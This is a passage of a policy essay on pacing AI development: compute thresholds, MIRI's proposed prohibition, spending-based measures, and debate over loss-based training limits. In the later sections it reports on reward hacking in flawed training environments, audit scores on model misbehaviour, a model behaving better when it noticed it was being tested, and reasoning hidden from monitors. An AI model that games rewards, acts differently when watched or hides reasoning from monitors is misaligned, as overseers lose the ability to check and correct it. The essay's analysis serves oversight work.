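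Under the agreement, states would restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or otherwise undermines the threshold, and they would have to lower the threshold if dangerous models became possible beneath it. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. Inspectors might keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. That may be feasible while only a fairly small number of people can advance the frontier, but it would work far less well once AI systems can do the research.

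Plan A, a proposal described by backslashN, took the opposite approach. Its rationale was that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to use them. That reasoning fails if a modest, unmonitored group of chips becomes sufficient. MIRI's approach avoids this weakness by policing knowledge, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Governments also keep nuclear weapon designs secret, but someone who obtains a design still needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

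The separate limit on post-training, meant for improvements to existing models, may be too loose. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 37 billion active parameters, so the reinforcement learning that raised its mathematics score fivefold took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP at most, which is below the limit. The limit on training, however, would forbid many harmless models. A model with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would ban a developer from training this model, whereas a reporting rule would only require the developer to file a report.

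Barnett accepts these drawbacks because mistakes in the other direction may be permanent. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the parameters of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. Once a dangerous model exists, other states can't verify that its owner has deleted every copy. Barnett acknowledges that such comprehensive monitoring may be less relevant to governments that accept much less certainty, such as those that rely on reporting or legal liability. Most laws now in force take that approach, so evidence strong enough to rule out MIRI's prohibition wouldn't necessarily rule them out.

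### One training run and a whole company

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, while most of its training runs have stayed under 10^26 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

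As a rough calculation, suppose an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. One quarter's spending would pay for about 70 such runs, but Anthropic spends most of the money on other things, including serving its customers, so the total doesn't show how much goes into research.

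According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes in his article that compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But he argues that the total compute of a training run reflects a model's capability much less well than the model's pretraining loss does. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, and without slowing its own research.

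The two claims are compatible. A drug company's research budget is a much better predictor of how good its next drug will be than the cost of manufacturing one batch. Similarly, thousands of small experiments can produce a method that needs little compute for the final training run. If so, compute still gives a company a large advantage, but a law based only on the final run's compute will leave out most of what the company used.

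### What could replace the FLOP count?

The main alternatives differ in when officials could learn the figure and in what it leaves out.

| Measure | When it is available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of one training run | Before training, as an estimate | Better methods, distillation, scaffolds and later use |
| A developer's total compute | At any time, from accounts and suppliers | Small developers who build on other people's models |
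| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Reinforcement learning and later improvements |
| Tested capability | After training | Abilities that the tests don't reveal |

Tested capability is the measure closest to the danger, and Heim and Koessler agree that it is a better proxy for risk than compute. They reject it only as an initial filter, because it is expensive to measure and available too late. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that a model trained at a new scale may have abilities nobody has seen before, which existing tests may miss. A compute threshold at least identifies a model as unusually large without requiring anyone to guess what it might do.

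A developer's size is easier to establish. California's law already uses annual revenue as a test of size. A law based on a developer's spending on compute, rather than the FLOP in one run, would cover a company like Anthropic however efficiently it trained each model. It would also address much of Sacks's complaint about the cost to small firms. But it would miss a small company that fine-tunes a powerful open model for a dangerous purpose, and it would not identify which of a large company's models need attention.

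Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a more specific measure for slowing AI development. They would restrict the total compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities, not just the compute used in its largest run. Deciding what to count is difficult. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would also discourage safety research. They prefer to exclude narrowly defined safety work and some product development, and to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They would not count activities that use little compute.

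This would cover the experiments that a threshold for single runs leaves out, but officials would have to judge what each project is for, which is much harder than adding up operations. The measure also tracks how fast a company can advance, so officials would still need another way to tell whether a particular model is dangerous.

### Pachocki's limits and Kaplan's objections

Pachocki wants to use pretraining loss to set limits on training as well as to compare developers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning.

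Pachocki warns that developers may not be testing for the abilities that will appear as loss falls further. This is a good reason to want a measure like loss, because developers can test only for abilities that someone has thought of. Loss is also available before reinforcement learning begins and, unlike a FLOP count, reflects better data and algorithms in pretraining. Tenobrus, whom thezvi quotes, isn't sure loss is the right measure for pacing but calls it "directionally much better than just compute", since much of the recent speed-up seems to come from efficiency.

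Kaplan agrees that developers must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, but he has three objections to using loss as the limit. The simplest is that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, as his comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 illustrates.

He also thinks companies could distort the measure too easily. A developer under a limit could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a low score on a general capability index, the developer would have to offer a worse product or lie, and according to 机器之心, he thinks auditors would find the lie more easily. A FLOP limit also has some advantage here. Heim and Koessler argue that with a given method, a developer who cuts compute generally ends up with a weaker model, so staying under the limit lowers the risk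 as intended.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could respond to a limit on pretraining alone by giving smaller pretrained models much heavier reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous, because a badly designed task can reward a model for misbehaving or for chasing a high score. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) mentions evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents at Anthropic.

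To support this, Kaplan published misbehaviour scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from smallest to largest pretrained base | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior. The comparison shows what happened as the pretrained model grew, but not what happens when a developer swaps pretraining for more reinforcement learning. Testing that would require giving copies of one small model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and auditing each copy.

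Kaplan also acknowledges a risk on the other side. As loss falls, models can do more without writing down reasoning that a monitor could read. OpenAI has found this in its own models, and it also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. They may, but a better monitor is of limited help if the relevant reasoning is never written down.

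Even if these problems were solved, developers would still need to measure loss the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but developers would also have to use the same text, which none of their models could have been trained on.

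Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it first appears. Pachocki's limits would also use other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but wants to add measures of general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who could test models before release. Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan proposes to pace development by the number of FLOP used in a single training run.

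Kaplan also supports Amodei's idea that a company should wait a number of days after finishing a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities. The wait would make tested capability a more practical trigger, because those evaluators could have results before the model begins to help build its successor. It would not help with precautions that must be in place before training ends, such as protection against theft. For those, an estimate of compute is still one of the few figures available in time.
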